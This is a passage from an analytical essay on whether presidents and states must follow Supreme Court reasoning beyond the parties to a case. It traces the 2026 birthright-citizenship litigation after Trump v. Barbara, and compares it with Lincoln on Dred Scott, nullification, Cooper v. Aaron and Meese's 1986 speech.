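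In line with these rules, Roberts read "jurisdiction" in the Amendment to mean the power to govern. The United States has that power over almost everyone in its territory, including people who are there unlawfully or briefly. He found the same rule in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, the 1898 decision about a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents.

Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the 2025 order was illegal, but only because he thought it violated a federal citizenship statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026). The statute's wording, adopted in 1940, copies the Amendment. Congress knew then that *Wong Kim Ark* allowed only a few exceptions, and executive officials read the statute that way until 2025. Kavanaugh rejected the majority's constitutional holding and thought Congress could add exceptions by changing the statute.

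Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented. Thomas would limit the Amendment to children of people domiciled in the country, meaning those who have made it their permanent home. Alito would require that a child owe allegiance only to the United States. Gorsuch joined Thomas and added that the families had challenged the entire order, so they had to show that it had no lawful applications.

Most commentators counted the constitutional vote as five to four, as Just Security reports, and some warned that birthright citizenship was one vote from defeat. That count is a little misleading because Gorsuch also questioned whether the government could deny citizenship to children whose parents live permanently in the country in defiance of immigration law. The majority's support is therefore narrowest on the children of temporary visitors.

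The Supreme Court's formal judgment, which contains none of this reasoning, is a single sentence affirming the judgment of the district court in New Hampshire. That court had temporarily barred the government from enforcing the 2025 order against a class of affected children. On the narrowest view of what binds a president, he could not enforce the order against that class, but he had no duty to accept Roberts's account of the Amendment.

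### A new order in the Court's name

Trump did not claim that freedom. On 6 August, 37 days after the decision, he signed Executive Order 14418. Its opening section, in the White House's *Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (2026), quotes *Barbara* as extending citizenship to children "for whom no extraterritorial fiction applie[s]". The order then lists, "non-exhaustively", children who supposedly fall outside that rule. When neither parent is a citizen, federal agencies may not issue or accept documents recognising a child's citizenship if any of the following applies:

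- either parent is an "alien enemy", a term that here includes members of designated terrorist groups
- either parent works for a foreign government in an official capacity, or for an international organisation with immunity
- either parent paid for the mother to be in the country to give birth, paid a surrogate there, or used fraud to obtain citizenship for the child
- the birth took place in a territory where no federal statute confers citizenship

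The administration thus formally kept Solicitor General John Sauer's promise in *CASA* to respect the Court's opinions as well as its judgments. The State Department's *Executive Order 14160* page lists the 2025 order as superseded. But Trump described his aim differently, calling *Barbara* "a very, very unfortunate decision" and adding that "we're making adjustments because it's very unfair", according to ABC News' *Judge blocks latest Trump effort to restrict birthright citizenship* (2026).

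Replacing the order also gave the government a procedural advantage. The families in New Hampshire argued that the judge should block the new order simply because it conflicted with *Barbara*. In a filing of 25 August, the U.S. government (2026) answered that the families' complaint did not mention the new order and that the judge would have to consider afresh whether they deserved an injunction. A final judgment would normally stop the government from reopening the same question against the same people. But *Barbara* had affirmed only a preliminary injunction, which is not final, so even the families who had won had to go back to court.

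### Judge Boardman protects the original class

At a hearing on 28 August, Judge Deborah Boardman refused the Maryland families' first request because their complaint, too, predated the order. They supplemented the complaint that day, and she granted an injunction on 2 September. Her opinion in *CASA, Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) covers children born after 19 February 2025 whom the 2025 order had targeted. The class definition depends on both parents' immigration status and is identical to the one in *Barbara*.

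The government argued that nobody had yet threatened these children, but Boardman disagreed. One mother, Monica, came from Venezuela, and officials had labelled other Venezuelans members of the gang Tren de Aragua on flimsy evidence. Another, Andrea, had fled Mexico after a cartel member assaulted her, and her child's father had a close relative in that cartel. Both feared that officials would call them or their children's fathers alien enemies. Two other mothers feared that buying a plane ticket might count as paying for citizenship. Government lawyers said that the order applied only to future births, but they did not provide a sworn statement saying so when Boardman asked for one.

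The government claimed that *Barbara* held only that a parent's unlawful or temporary presence does not disqualify a child from citizenship, and that some other fact about the parents still could. Boardman answered that the Court had gone further and declared the children in the class "citizens at birth". The dissenters had read the decision the same way. Alito complained that it gave citizenship to the children of "birth tourists", women who come only to give birth and then go home.

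The government found one flaw in the definition of the class. Ambassadors are temporarily present in the United States, so the definition literally includes their children, who are not citizens. Boardman admitted that the government had "a point". But the government's own guidance on the 2025 order had excluded diplomats' children, so neither side had thought they were in the class. She invited the government to ask for a clearer definition.

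She wrote that *Barbara* "is the law of the land" and that the president must follow it, citing Marshall's "province and duty" sentence from *Marbury*. Her ruling did not depend on that broad claim, because the children in her class had already won in the Supreme Court through an identical class. They therefore resemble Ruiz more than Cole. She also declined to decide whether each new exception was valid for anyone else. Her injunction does not cover the president himself, the provision on territories or the publication of guidance.

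### Judge Cooper reaches the new exceptions

Boardman's class left out some children. For example, its definition is based on the mother's immigration status, so it does not clearly cover a child born to an American surrogate for parents who live abroad. Three families filed a separate suit in Washington on 28 September. Curran (2026) reports in *Federal judge blocks Trump’s birthright citizenship order* that Judge Christopher Cooper ruled for them on 25 November. His class covers children born on or after 6 August in the categories that the order added, according to The Dispute Index's *Birthright citizenship executive order blocked by Judge Cooper* (2026).

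Cooper had to decide the question Boardman had avoided. He held that the president "cannot carve out new exceptions" for children born in the country and subject to its laws. Inquisitr's *Judge Cooper blocks Trump's newer citizenship order in 2nd ruling against it* (2026) reports that he thought the Amendment might in theory permit exceptions beyond the old ones, but said Congress had not authorised any. He read the exception for enemies as applying only to hostile forces occupying American territory, and called the government's broader idea of occupation "outside-the-box". He also noted that foreign parents who hire an American surrogate do so because they want American law to govern the child.

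A White House spokeswoman called Cooper an activist judge and insisted that the order was consistent with the Supreme Court's "holdings and analysis". She did not claim that the president could disregard those holdings.

The administration kept working on the policy during these suits. Two days after Boardman's ruling, the Department of Homeland Security wrote one of the order's categories into a regulation whose text acknowledged her injunction, according to IMI Daily's *Court Blocks Trump’s New Birthright Order, DHS Writes It Into Regulation Anyway*. In October the Justice Department asked Boardman to lift the injunction. It relied on new guidance limiting the policy to future births, which it said left the original families with no stake in the case, according to Law360's *DOJ Urges Judge To Lift Block On Birthright Citizenship Order*. Cooper refused to suspend his own injunction during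 any appeal. As of 27 November, The Dispute Index listed an appeal from his ruling only as a possibility.

Most departmentalists would accept both injunctions, so neither depends on judicial supremacy. Departmentalists and judicial supremacists disagree about what Trump was free to do on 6 August, before either judge had ruled.

### Rejecting a precedent, narrowing it or testing it

Suppose the Supreme Court has ruled for Ruiz, and the director wants to fine Cole. He might say openly that the Court was wrong and fine everyone except Ruiz. He would be rejecting the precedent, as Congress and Lincoln did when they banned slavery in the territories.

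He might instead read the precedent narrowly and say that Ruiz's case concerned ordinary parkland, while Cole was standing in a military cemetery. Even a supremacist has to allow narrow readings, because officials cannot follow an opinion without deciding which situations it covers. But an honest narrow reading is hard to tell from a disguised rejection of the precedent. It helps to ask whether the reading fits the reasons the Court gave and whether the dissenters understood the decision the same way.

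By these standards, the parts of Order 14418 vary widely in strength. Ambassadors' children were never citizens by birth, and the provision on territories restates existing practice. The government's best argument for a new exception concerns other foreign officials. Roberts quoted Marshall's remark that a foreign ruler has no reason to want visitors exempt from American law if they are "not employed by" him, which suggests that employees might differ. But the exception for ambassadors depends on their immunity, and a foreign government's accountant who lacks immunity can be tried for theft like anyone else. The "alien enemy" provision is weaker still, since a gang member in Houston holds no territory against the government.

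The provision on birth tourism can't be reconciled with the opinion. Roberts himself used the example of a foreign mother who gives birth in Britain and leaves the next day, and her child is a subject regardless of how she paid for the voyage. On this point, Trump's position resembles the one Lincoln attacked Stephen Douglas for holding, because Trump affirmed the Court's rule but ordered officials to deny its benefit to people it plainly covers.

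A director who wanted to bring a test case would fine one person, tell the courts that he hoped to overturn the precedent, and leave everyone else alone until they ruled. The government did something close to this in 1895, when officials in San Francisco refused to let Wong Kim Ark land after a trip to China. It then argued that earlier attorneys general and courts had been wrong about birthright citizenship. It lost, and testing the rule mainly hurt one man, whom officials held aboard ships for months. Order 14418 required every agency to deny documents to whole categories of children at once, so it was not a test case.

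### Lincoln and Trump compared

Anyone who defends Lincoln's response to *Dred Scott* has to explain whether the same defence covers Trump. The answer is fairly clear under Lincoln's own tests.

| Lincoln's test | *Dred Scott* | *Barbara* |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous? | No, 7–2 | No, 6–3 against the order and 5–4 on the Constitution |
| Free of apparent partisan bias? | No, the majority were all Democrats | Largely, since presidents of both parties had appointed the majority |
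| What lawyers expected? | No, many were shocked | Yes, the rule was already widely accepted |
| In line with government practice? | No | Mostly, apart from a period in the late nineteenth century |
| Free of false history? | No | The majority and the dissenters disagree |
| Reaffirmed over the years? | No | Yes, the Court has followed the 1898 rule repeatedly |

*Barbara* is not unanimous, but Lincoln accepted that long reaffirmation could make up for that, and *Wong Kim Ark* had stood for 128 years. By Lincoln's tests, the rule that covers the original class is about as settled as a divided Court can make it. Trump could still call the decision wrong, support a constitutional amendment or choose justices who disagree with it, but Lincoln's speeches do not support denying documents to children the decision covers.

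The two presidents also acted with different authority. Congress passed the ban on slavery in the territories, whereas Trump acted alone. Cooper stressed that Congress had approved no new exceptions. Trump and others have since urged Congress to change the citizenship statute, which Kavanaugh's opinion would allow.

Lincoln used the distinction between judgment and opinion to extend freedom, while Trump used it to take citizenship away. That difference matters morally, but it cannot serve as a neutral legal test. Bates's advice gave Black sailors a status and took nothing from anyone else. The 1862 ban, however, denied slaveholders a supposed right, since Taney had held that the Constitution let them take enslaved people into the territories. We approve of the ban because Taney was wrong. But Trump thinks Roberts was wrong, and a rule for officials has to work even while they disagree about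 which opinions are wrong.

### Who pays while the question stays open

Critics of the distinction, like supporters of universal injunctions, complain that people in Cole's position go without their rights until they can sue. Order 14418 gives a rough measure of the delay. The original class, which already had lawyers and a Supreme Court victory, waited 27 days for a new injunction. Children covered only by Cooper's class waited 111 days, and a newborn may need a passport or public benefits in that time. In the Maryland case, Boardman quoted an appeals court's finding that even a temporary loss of citizenship would "very likely leave permanent scars".

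Class actions weaken the objection because every family doesn't have to sue separately. They don't answer it completely, since a president can issue another order with new categories and make families wait again. The word "non-exhaustively" in Order 14418 leaves room for that.

Defenders reply that without some official resistance, the Court could never correct its mistakes. It can reconsider a rule only in a live case. If every official had obeyed Taney's opinion, Congress would have passed no ban on slavery in the territories, and no slaveholder would have had a ban to challenge. The people the decision hurt most could not easily reopen the question either, because Taney had denied that they were citizens and so could not use citizenship as a basis for suing in federal court. The same problem would arise if *Barbara* were mistaken. A child whom the government treats as a citizen has no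 reason to sue, and hardly anyone else would have standing.

History supports this reply only in part. The Court never overruled *Dred Scott*, as Lincoln had hoped it would. Congress declared in the Civil Rights Act of 1866 that people born in the country were citizens, but opponents objected that a statute could not set aside the Court's precedent, and Congress turned to the Fourteenth Amendment to remove the doubt. Overturning the decision by amendment took eleven years and a civil war. But Bates's advice helped, because members of Congress drew on it when they wrote the 1866 Act.

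The reply also justifies less resistance than its defenders usually want. The Court needs only one live case to reconsider a precedent, so the government need not deny thousands of people their rights. If the administration wanted to argue that the exception for ambassadors covers a foreign consulate's accountant, it could refuse a passport to one such accountant's child, explain why in court, and keep issuing passports to the rest. That child would still be harmed for the sake of the government's argument, so the government should at least ask for a quick ruling and pay the family's lawyers.

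## Resisting a Supreme Court ruling from a state

State officials have defied the Supreme Court more openly than presidents have, although their constitutional case for doing so is weaker. They have usually claimed either *interposition*, a state's right to resist a federal act it finds unconstitutional, or *nullification*, its right to treat such an act as void within its borders.

Suppose the Supreme Court upholds the leaflet law, but Virginia's legislature still thinks the law violates the First Amendment. Virginia might interpose by passing a formal protest or by sending state troopers to stop rangers from fining Ana Ruiz. It would nullify the law by declaring that it has no force in Virginia. Now suppose the Court rules for Ruiz instead, and Oregon has a similar ban for its own state parks. If Oregon keeps fining Ben Cole under that ban, it is refusing to give up a state law that is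 unconstitutional under the Court's reasoning. Southern legislatures in the 1950s also called this kind of refusal interposition.

### Why a state has a weaker claim than a president

Departmentalists treat Congress, the president and the courts as equal departments, but a state is not one of them. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI binds state judges to federal law, even when their own state's constitution conflicts with it. State legislators and executive officers must also swear to support the federal Constitution.

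A state could argue that Article VI requires it to follow the Constitution, not the Supreme Court's reading of it. Virginia's highest court made a version of this argument in 1815. Its judges, including Jefferson's correspondent Spencer Roane, refused to carry out a Supreme Court judgment about land because they denied that the Court could review state court decisions. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), Justice Joseph Story answered that Article III gives the federal courts power over certain kinds of cases, wherever those cases begin. He added that without such review, the Constitution might mean something different in each state.

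States also can't rely on the democratic argument that Jefferson made for presidents, who answer to voters across the country. Virginia's legislators answer only to Virginians, even when their refusal to follow a federal law burdens people in other states.

### Virginia and Kentucky protest against the Sedition Act

Jefferson and Madison wrote the best-known texts supporting state resistance to federal authority. In 1798, while vice president, Jefferson secretly drafted resolutions for Kentucky's legislature against the Alien and Sedition Acts. They described the Constitution as a compact among the states and claimed that each state could judge for itself when Congress had violated it. Madison's milder resolutions for Virginia declared that the states had a duty "to interpose" against a dangerous abuse of federal power.

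Kentucky's legislators removed the word "nullification" from Jefferson's draft of the 1798 resolutions. In 1799 they called nullification the "rightful remedy" for unauthorised federal acts, but in the same document they promised to obey federal law and oppose the Alien and Sedition Acts only by constitutional means. Neither Kentucky nor Virginia tried to stop a prosecution under the Acts. Several northern legislatures rejected the resolutions, and Vermont's replied that only the federal courts could decide whether an Act of Congress was valid.

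In an 1800 report defending Virginia's position, Madison accepted that the courts might have the final say over the other federal departments, but not over the states that had made the compact. Yet he also described a legislature's declaration that a federal law was unconstitutional as an expression of opinion, meant to make people think, so by that account Virginia had claimed little more than the right to object.

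Thirty years later, politicians in South Carolina cited both sets of resolutions in support of a state's right to block federal law. Madison, by then almost eighty, denied that Virginia had claimed such a right. He pointed out that its resolutions referred to "the states" in the plural. He explained that the states could interpose together, for example by amending the Constitution, but that one state could not suspend a law by itself. Jefferson had died in 1826, and his draft was harder to reconcile with Madison's position because it referred to nullification. Madison interpreted this as the natural right of any people to revolt against unbearable oppression. That reading separates Jefferson's view from South Carolina's theory, but only by treating nullification as revolution, which no constitution can authorise.

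### South Carolina nullifies the tariff

Federal taxes on imports protected northern factories but hurt South Carolina's planters, who sold cotton abroad and bought manufactured goods. To resist those taxes, John C. Calhoun, Andrew Jackson's vice president, proposed that a state convention could declare a federal law void. The law would then stay suspended in that state unless three-quarters of the states amended the Constitution to give Congress the disputed power.

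Madison objected that Calhoun's procedure would let seven states impose their reading of the Constitution on the other seventeen. The Union had 24 states, so an amendment needed ratification by 18, and any seven could block one.

In November 1832 a South Carolina convention adopted an ordinance that declared the tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void and forbade anyone to collect them in the state after 1 February 1833. The Supreme Court had not ruled on the tariffs, and the convention tried to keep it from doing so by banning appeals to the Court in cases about the ordinance. The convention also required state officials to swear to enforce the ordinance and threatened to leave the Union if the federal government used force.

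Jackson had vetoed the Bank bill that July, insisting that each officer supports the Constitution as he understands it. In December he denied that South Carolina could act on its own interpretation. He proclaimed that the Constitution "forms a government, not a league", and that people who thought a federal law unconstitutional could appeal to the courts or seek an amendment. His two positions are consistent if only the branches of the federal government may interpret the Constitution independently.

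Congress then passed the Force Act, which let Jackson use the army and navy to collect the tariff, and a new tariff law that would gradually lower the rates. South Carolina's convention withdrew its ordinance. It also nullified the Force Act, but by then the act no longer mattered. Nullification failed as a legal claim, and no other state had adopted the theory, but threatening it helped South Carolina get lower tariffs.

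### Wisconsin frees an abolitionist

Opponents of slavery took up the same doctrine in the 1850s. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made federal officials help slaveholders recapture people who had escaped, and it denied the accused a jury trial. In March 1854 a federal marshal was holding Joshua Glover, who had escaped slavery in Missouri, in a jail in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. A crowd broke in and freed him, and he reached Canada. Federal officials charged Sherman Booth, an abolitionist newspaper editor, with helping him escape.

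Wisconsin's supreme court held the Act unconstitutional and ordered the marshal, Stephen Ableman, to release Booth. After a federal jury convicted Booth, the Wisconsin judges freed him again. When the US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, the Wisconsin judges told their clerk not to send the record.

Chief Justice Taney, who had written *Dred Scott* two years earlier, held for a unanimous Court in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859) that a state judge may ask why someone is in custody, but must stop once he learns that the prisoner is held under federal authority. Taney reasoned that otherwise each state could free anyone convicted under a federal law its judges disapproved of. He added that the founders had created a national court so that the federal government and the states would not have to settle such conflicts by force. He also declared the Fugitive Slave Act fully constitutional.

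Wisconsin's legislature called the decision void, in language taken from the Kentucky Resolutions, and recommended "positive defiance". Federal officers arrested Booth again in 1860, and he stayed in custody for most of the next year, until President James Buchanan released him shortly before leaving office.

By then southern politicians were demanding that the national government suppress nullification, which their predecessors had invented. When South Carolina seceded in December 1860, its convention complained that Wisconsin and a dozen other northern states had nullified or made useless the federal laws on returning fugitive slaves.

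Some of those states had used a lawful method that resembles nullification. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), Justice Story had written that states could not obstruct the recapture of fugitives, but the federal government could not force state officials to take part. Several states then closed their jails to slave catchers and told their officers not to help. Under the same principle today, Virginia could refuse to let its troopers help rangers enforce the leaflet law, even if the Supreme Court had upheld that law. Virginia could not, however, arrest the rangers or order their prisoners released.

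### Interposition after *Brown*

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools, which seventeen states then required, violates the Fourteenth Amendment. In early 1956 Virginia's legislature declared that the decision lacked any constitutional authority and that the state was "under no obligation to accept supinely" such a ruling. Virginia argued that the Court had in effect amended the Constitution, which can be amended only through the procedure in Article V. Schmidt (2019), in *Cooper v. Aaron and Judicial Supremacy*, treats this resolution as typical. Georgia's legislature accused the justices of defying the supreme law of the land, and Alabama, Mississippi and South Carolina issued similar statements.

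Virginia's argument that the Court had amended the Constitution assumes that the Court misread it, which is what Virginia needed to prove. Requiring an amendment first also has the defect that Madison found in Calhoun's remedy, because it lets a minority of states prevail. In 1956 an amendment needed the approval of 36 of the 48 states, so 13 could block it. The seventeen states that had required segregation could have kept it forever by demanding an amendment and then refusing to ratify it.

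In March 1956 nearly every southern member of Congress signed the Southern Manifesto, which called *Brown* a "clear abuse of judicial power". The signers promised to seek its reversal only by lawful means, so their statement was closer to Lincoln's position on *Dred Scott* than to Calhoun's doctrine of nullification. But Schmidt credits the manifesto with turning scattered discontent into a united movement, and that movement also used unlawful means. In 1960 a federal court in Louisiana held that interposition "is not a constitutional doctrine", and the Supreme Court quoted the ruling with approval.

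### Little Rock

Little Rock, Arkansas, at first meant to comply. In May 1955 its school board approved a plan to desegregate the high schools in 1957 and every grade by 1963. Black families sued to speed it up, but a federal court upheld the plan, so the board was now under a court order to carry it out. In September 1957, nine Black students were to enter Central High School, which had more than 2,000 students.

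The day before the nine students were due to start school, Governor Orval Faubus sent the Arkansas National Guard to keep them out. According to findings quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the school had not asked for troops and no crowd had yet gathered. Soldiers turned the students away for three weeks, until a federal judge ordered Faubus and the Guard's officers to stop and the Guard withdrew. The students then went in under police protection, but officers took them out that morning because the police could not control the mob outside. President Dwight Eisenhower sent in the army, and eight of the nine students lasted the year despite constant harassment.

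In February 1958 the board asked to send the Black students back to segregated schools and postpone the plan. It eventually proposed a delay of two and a half years. The trial judge agreed, citing "chaos, bedlam and turmoil" at the school. An appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court met in a special summer session to hear the case. The board's lawyer argued that people in Arkansas had a right to doubt whether *Brown* was final while their governor was telling them it might not be. Schmidt records that Chief Justice Earl Warren lost patience and told the lawyer he had never heard anyone argue that a governor's view of the law should control a court.

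The Court ruled against the board on 12 September, just before the new school year, and published its reasons on 29 September. All nine justices signed the opinion, an unusual step meant to show that they all still stood by *Brown*.

### The ground that decided the case

Most of the opinion in *Cooper* does not depend on judicial supremacy. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and a state acts through all its officials. The school board was acting for Arkansas, so it could not use the disorder as an excuse when the state's governor and legislature had caused it. Nor could anyone preserve order by taking away the students' constitutional rights. The justices wrote that this was "enough to dispose of the case".

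A departmentalist who thinks officials must obey judgments could accept all of this, because the board and its superintendent were parties to the suit and had a court order to follow. A separate injunction covered Faubus and the Guard. The Black students of Little Rock were closer to Ruiz, who had won her own judgment in the leaflet case, than to Cole.

### From *Marbury* to supreme law

The justices then decided to answer the claim by Faubus and the legislature that *Brown* did not bind them. Their argument has five steps:

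1. Article VI makes the Constitution the supreme law of the land.
2. *Marbury* held that courts have the province and duty to say what the law is.
3. *Marbury* therefore made federal judges "supreme in the exposition of the law of the Constitution", a principle the country has respected ever since.
4. It follows that the Court's interpretation of the Fourteenth Amendment in *Brown* is itself supreme law, which Article VI makes binding on the states.
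5. State officials swear to support the Constitution, so those who fight against it break their oaths.

*Marbury* does not support the third step. Marshall showed that a court must interpret the Constitution to decide a case, but he did not show that everyone else must adopt its interpretation. Teaching American History calls the attribution to *Marbury* incorrect and notes that the Court had never before declared itself the supreme interpreter. The claim that the country has respected the principle is no more accurate, given what Jefferson, Jackson and Lincoln said. The law professor Sanford Levinson wrote that a generous grader would give a D to a student who made that claim in an exam.

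The fourth step also has a gap, because even if the Court is the highest interpreter of the Constitution, its interpretation need not have the same legal status as the text. The fifth step depends on the fourth. The oath is to support "this Constitution", and without the fourth step Faubus could say that he was supporting it as he understood it.

The other precedents in this part of the opinion support a narrower conclusion. In *United States v. Peters* (1809), Pennsylvania had tried to annul a federal judgment. This was the dispute in which Madison refused to help the governor. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the governor of Texas had used martial law to limit oil production despite a federal court's order. Both states had tried to defeat a ruling in a particular case, which is different from declining to apply a precedent in other cases.

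Schmidt recounts that Justice John Marshall Harlan drafted an alternative closing section that left out *Marbury*. Harlan relied instead on the oath clause and on the Court's final responsibility for constitutional questions "under our federal system". His reasoning needed more support, but it would have fitted the dispute better because it concerned the relationship between the states and the nation and did not require ranking the Court above Congress or the president. Justice William Brennan, the opinion's main author, insisted on keeping *Marbury*. His first draft had admitted that the decision had critics "then and even now", but he removed the admission after his colleagues asked for a more forceful text.

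Their reasons were partly strategic. Justice Felix Frankfurter doubted that the Court could convince moderate white southerners that *Brown* was right, but thought it could persuade them, and especially their lawyers, to obey the Court. Eisenhower had found the same approach useful because he had private misgivings about *Brown* and avoided endorsing it. He told reporters instead that the Constitution is "as the Supreme Court interprets it" and that he had to conform.

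Frankfurter also published a concurrence a week after the main opinion. He wrote that officials and citizens remained free to criticise a decision, and that even the Court "has the last say only for a time", because it can reconsider its rulings and the people can amend the Constitution. He ruled out "active obstruction or defiance". This position is more defensible than the one critics usually attribute to *Cooper*.

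### What the declaration achieved

The broad claim, that *Brown* bound more than the parties to the lawsuit, mattered most to Black children in school districts that nobody had yet sued. Without it, each of those districts could wait until a judge ordered it to integrate. Most of them waited anyway. Voters in Little Rock chose to close their high schools for a year rather than integrate them. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

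*Cooper* therefore gave those children a strong statement of their rights but no quick way to enforce them. The nine students had entered Central High because they had a court order and a president willing to send troops. As Colorado Lawyer observes, Samuel Worcester won his case in the Supreme Court in 1832, but Jackson gave him no such help.

### Meese separates the Constitution from constitutional law

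The best-known attack on *Cooper* came from the federal government, in a speech that Ronald Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese, gave at Tulane University on 21 October 1986. In the text, published by the Department of Justice as *The Law of the Constitution* (1986), he distinguished the Constitution from *constitutional law*, the Supreme Court's decisions interpreting it. He said those decisions bind the parties and require the executive to enforce them, but do not become a supreme law that binds everyone "henceforth and forevermore". He called the logic of *Cooper* "at war with the Constitution" and with the rule of law.

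Meese argued that if the Court's decisions were supreme law, the Court could never overrule itself. Yet *Brown* had rejected the "separate but equal" doctrine, which the Court had approved in 1896. His argument is a good answer to the view that precedents have the same status as the constitutional text, but it does not defeat a more moderate form of judicial supremacy. Article VI makes federal statutes supreme law too, and everyone must follow them until Congress repeals them. A precedent could likewise bind everyone until the Court overrules it.

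Meese was less clear about the states. He gave the duty to interpret the Constitution to the "three coordinate branches" of the federal government, which would exclude Faubus. But he also said that citizens could respond to a decision through their state and local officials, and his main modern example was a state legislator. Lacayo, writing for *Time* in *Law*, identified him as Daniel Manion of Indiana, whom Reagan had recently made a federal judge. After the Court held in 1980 that Kentucky could not require schools to post the Ten Commandments, Manion co-sponsored a bill to permit such displays in Indiana, and the state senate passed it 39 to 9.

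Meese could defend Manion's vote by arguing that legislators must consider for themselves whether a bill is constitutional. A vote also gives courts a chance to reconsider their position. But once a law takes effect, a teacher who posts the Commandments under it exposes children to something the Court has said they have a right to avoid, and Meese did not say what the teacher should do.

### The reaction, and what Meese said he meant

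Ira Glasser, director of the American Civil Liberties Union, called Meese's speech "an invitation to lawlessness" and asked whether Meese wanted to undermine *Brown*. The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe warned that every government agency would become a law unto itself. Barry Goldstein, of the NAACP's legal defence fund, made the most practical objection, asking what would happen if every school district in the country introduced school prayer and opponents had to sue each one. Southern districts had resisted desegregation in this way after *Brown*, forcing opponents to sue district by district.

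Meese replied in the *Washington Post* on 13 November. He now accepted that the Court's constitutional decisions are law of the land, because they have "general applicability". This conceded much of what his critics wanted, since a school board that nobody has sued still has a reason to comply with *Brown* if the ruling applies generally. But he said only that decisions deserve "the greatest respect", which is weaker than a duty to obey, and he still defended the right to litigate and legislate against them.

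Meese also changed the speech when he published it as *The Law of the Constitution* in the *Tulane Law Review*. He now attacked "the logic of the dictum in *Cooper*" (Meese, 1987). A *dictum* is a remark that a court did not need to make to decide the case, so the new wording did not challenge the order to Little Rock's school board. He also removed his mistaken claim that the Court had given supreme status to the decision it reached that day, when the justices had been describing *Brown*.

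Rex Lee, Reagan's former solicitor general, offered a more careful version of the argument in *Meese on Constitutional Interpretation* (Lee, 1986). He wrote that members of Congress may vote against a bill, and a president may veto it, because they disagree with the Court about the Constitution. But he thought treating a ruling as binding only on the parties would produce "constitutional chaos". He considered *Cooper* an unfortunate example for Meese to use, because it involved state officials refusing to follow the Constitution as the Court had interpreted it.

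### Later defences of the speech

Legal scholars criticized Meese less harshly than the newspapers had. Tushnet (1987), in *The Supreme Court, the Supreme Law of the Land*, judged most of the speech "obviously correct" and the rest probably right. Levinson, a liberal, also thought that Meese might be largely correct, as Stick notes in *He Doth Protest Too Much*. William Pryor, who edited the law review as a student and later became a federal judge, recalls in Slattery, Pryor and Meese's *The Originalism Revolution Turns 30* (2017) that scholars of all political views admitted Meese was right. Pryor overstates the agreement, since he counts Lee among these scholars even though Lee had flatly rejected Lincoln's view, on which Meese relied.

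According to Schmidt, the argument keeps going wrong because *Cooper* combines a condemnation of segregation, a defence of the rule of law against mobs, and a claim that the Court is the supreme interpreter. Almost everyone now accepts the first two. When critics attack the claim of supremacy, its defenders accuse them of attacking *Brown*, and the critics retreat, as Meese did. Schmidt thinks that the claim goes against logic and history but that most Americans have come to accept it. Holloway (2019), in *Against Judicial Supremacy*, attributes that acceptance partly to gratitude for the Court's part in ending segregation. He thinks judicial supremacy conflicts with *The Federalist*, which he reads as supporting departmentalism.

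Popular acceptance gives officials a reason to follow the Court, but it cannot correct the flawed reasoning in *Cooper*, and gratitude for *Brown* is a poor guide to other cases. Taney's Court was as firm with Wisconsin in 1859, when it enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, as Warren's Court was with Arkansas over school desegregation in 1958. A rule that forbids states to obstruct federal judgments applies to both cases. Its defenders can fairly reply that letting states obstruct those judgments would also have applied to both, and would have kept the nine Black students out of Central High.

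Lawyers now cite *Cooper* against the federal executive. Colorado Lawyer argues that its reasoning applies to officials in every branch, and Judge Boardman used similar language when she told Trump to follow *Barbara*. The oath clause covers federal officers as well as state ones. But the decision's strongest grounds are that federal law is supreme over state law and that all the states need one Constitution, and neither applies to a president, who is a coordinate authority. To extend *Cooper* to him, a judicial supremacist has to rely on the opinion's inference from *Marbury*, which is its weakest part.

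## Declining to enforce or defend a statute

Daniel Webster argued against Jackson that once a bill became law, only the courts could decide whether it was valid. Modern presidents of both parties have rejected that view. If an earlier president signed the leaflet law, no court has ruled on it, and the new president believes it violates the First Amendment, he has three choices.

A president who thinks a statute is unconstitutional can still enforce it and defend it in court. For example, if rangers fine Ana Ruiz under the statute and she sues, Justice Department lawyers argue that the statute is valid. The president can also enforce the statute without defending it, so that rangers still fine Ruiz but the department's lawyers tell the judge she is right. Or he can do neither and tell the rangers not to enforce the statute against anyone.

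| Choice | What happens to Ruiz | Who argues for the law | Does a court decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce and defend | She pays fines until she wins | The Justice Department | Yes, if she sues |
| Enforce but not defend | She pays fines until she wins | Congress, or a lawyer the court invites | Usually, though an appeal may be difficult |
| Neither | Rangers leave her alone | Usually nobody | Only if the refusal injures someone who can sue |

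The third choice helps Ruiz most at first, but it does not get her a court ruling. The next president could start fining people again, perhaps even for leaflets they handed out while the law was not being enforced.

A president might also leave Ruiz alone because there are too few rangers. Lawyers call this choice of which violations to pursue *enforcement discretion*, and every government needs it because none can pursue them all. Unlike a correct constitutional objection, discretion neither makes the other violations legal nor justifies doing something that a statute forbids.

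### Whether a void statute is one of "the Laws"

Article II requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The most natural reading is that he must carry out the laws Congress makes, whether or not he likes them. A president who could set statutes aside would have the dispensing power that James II claimed.

Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti argued in a 1980 Department of Justice opinion that the courts can usually protect people hurt by the enforcement of an unconstitutional law, but nobody else can execute a valid law that the executive ignores. He warned that officials who ignored or attacked every Act they thought unconstitutional could upset the balance among the branches.

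The opposing argument relies on the same clause. It holds that the Constitution is also a law and ranks above statutes, so a president who carries out an unconstitutional statute breaks the higher law. Attorney General Jeremiah Black reasoned this way in 1860 about a statute that purported to appoint an officer. He wrote that every law must be carried out "so far forth as is consistent with the Constitution, and no further". The law professor Saikrishna Prakash argues that a president has a duty, not just a right, to disregard unconstitutional laws.

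Civiletti accepted that the duty to enforce has a limit. He thought the attorney general could lawfully refuse an order from Congress to imprison the opposition party without trial. Hardly anyone would disagree, so the dispute is over how sure a president must be that a statute is unconstitutional and whose opinion he should consult. Civiletti denied that this gave presidents a dispensing power, because in such a case the Constitution, not the president, sets the statute aside. But until a court rules, the president has to decide whether the Constitution has done so.

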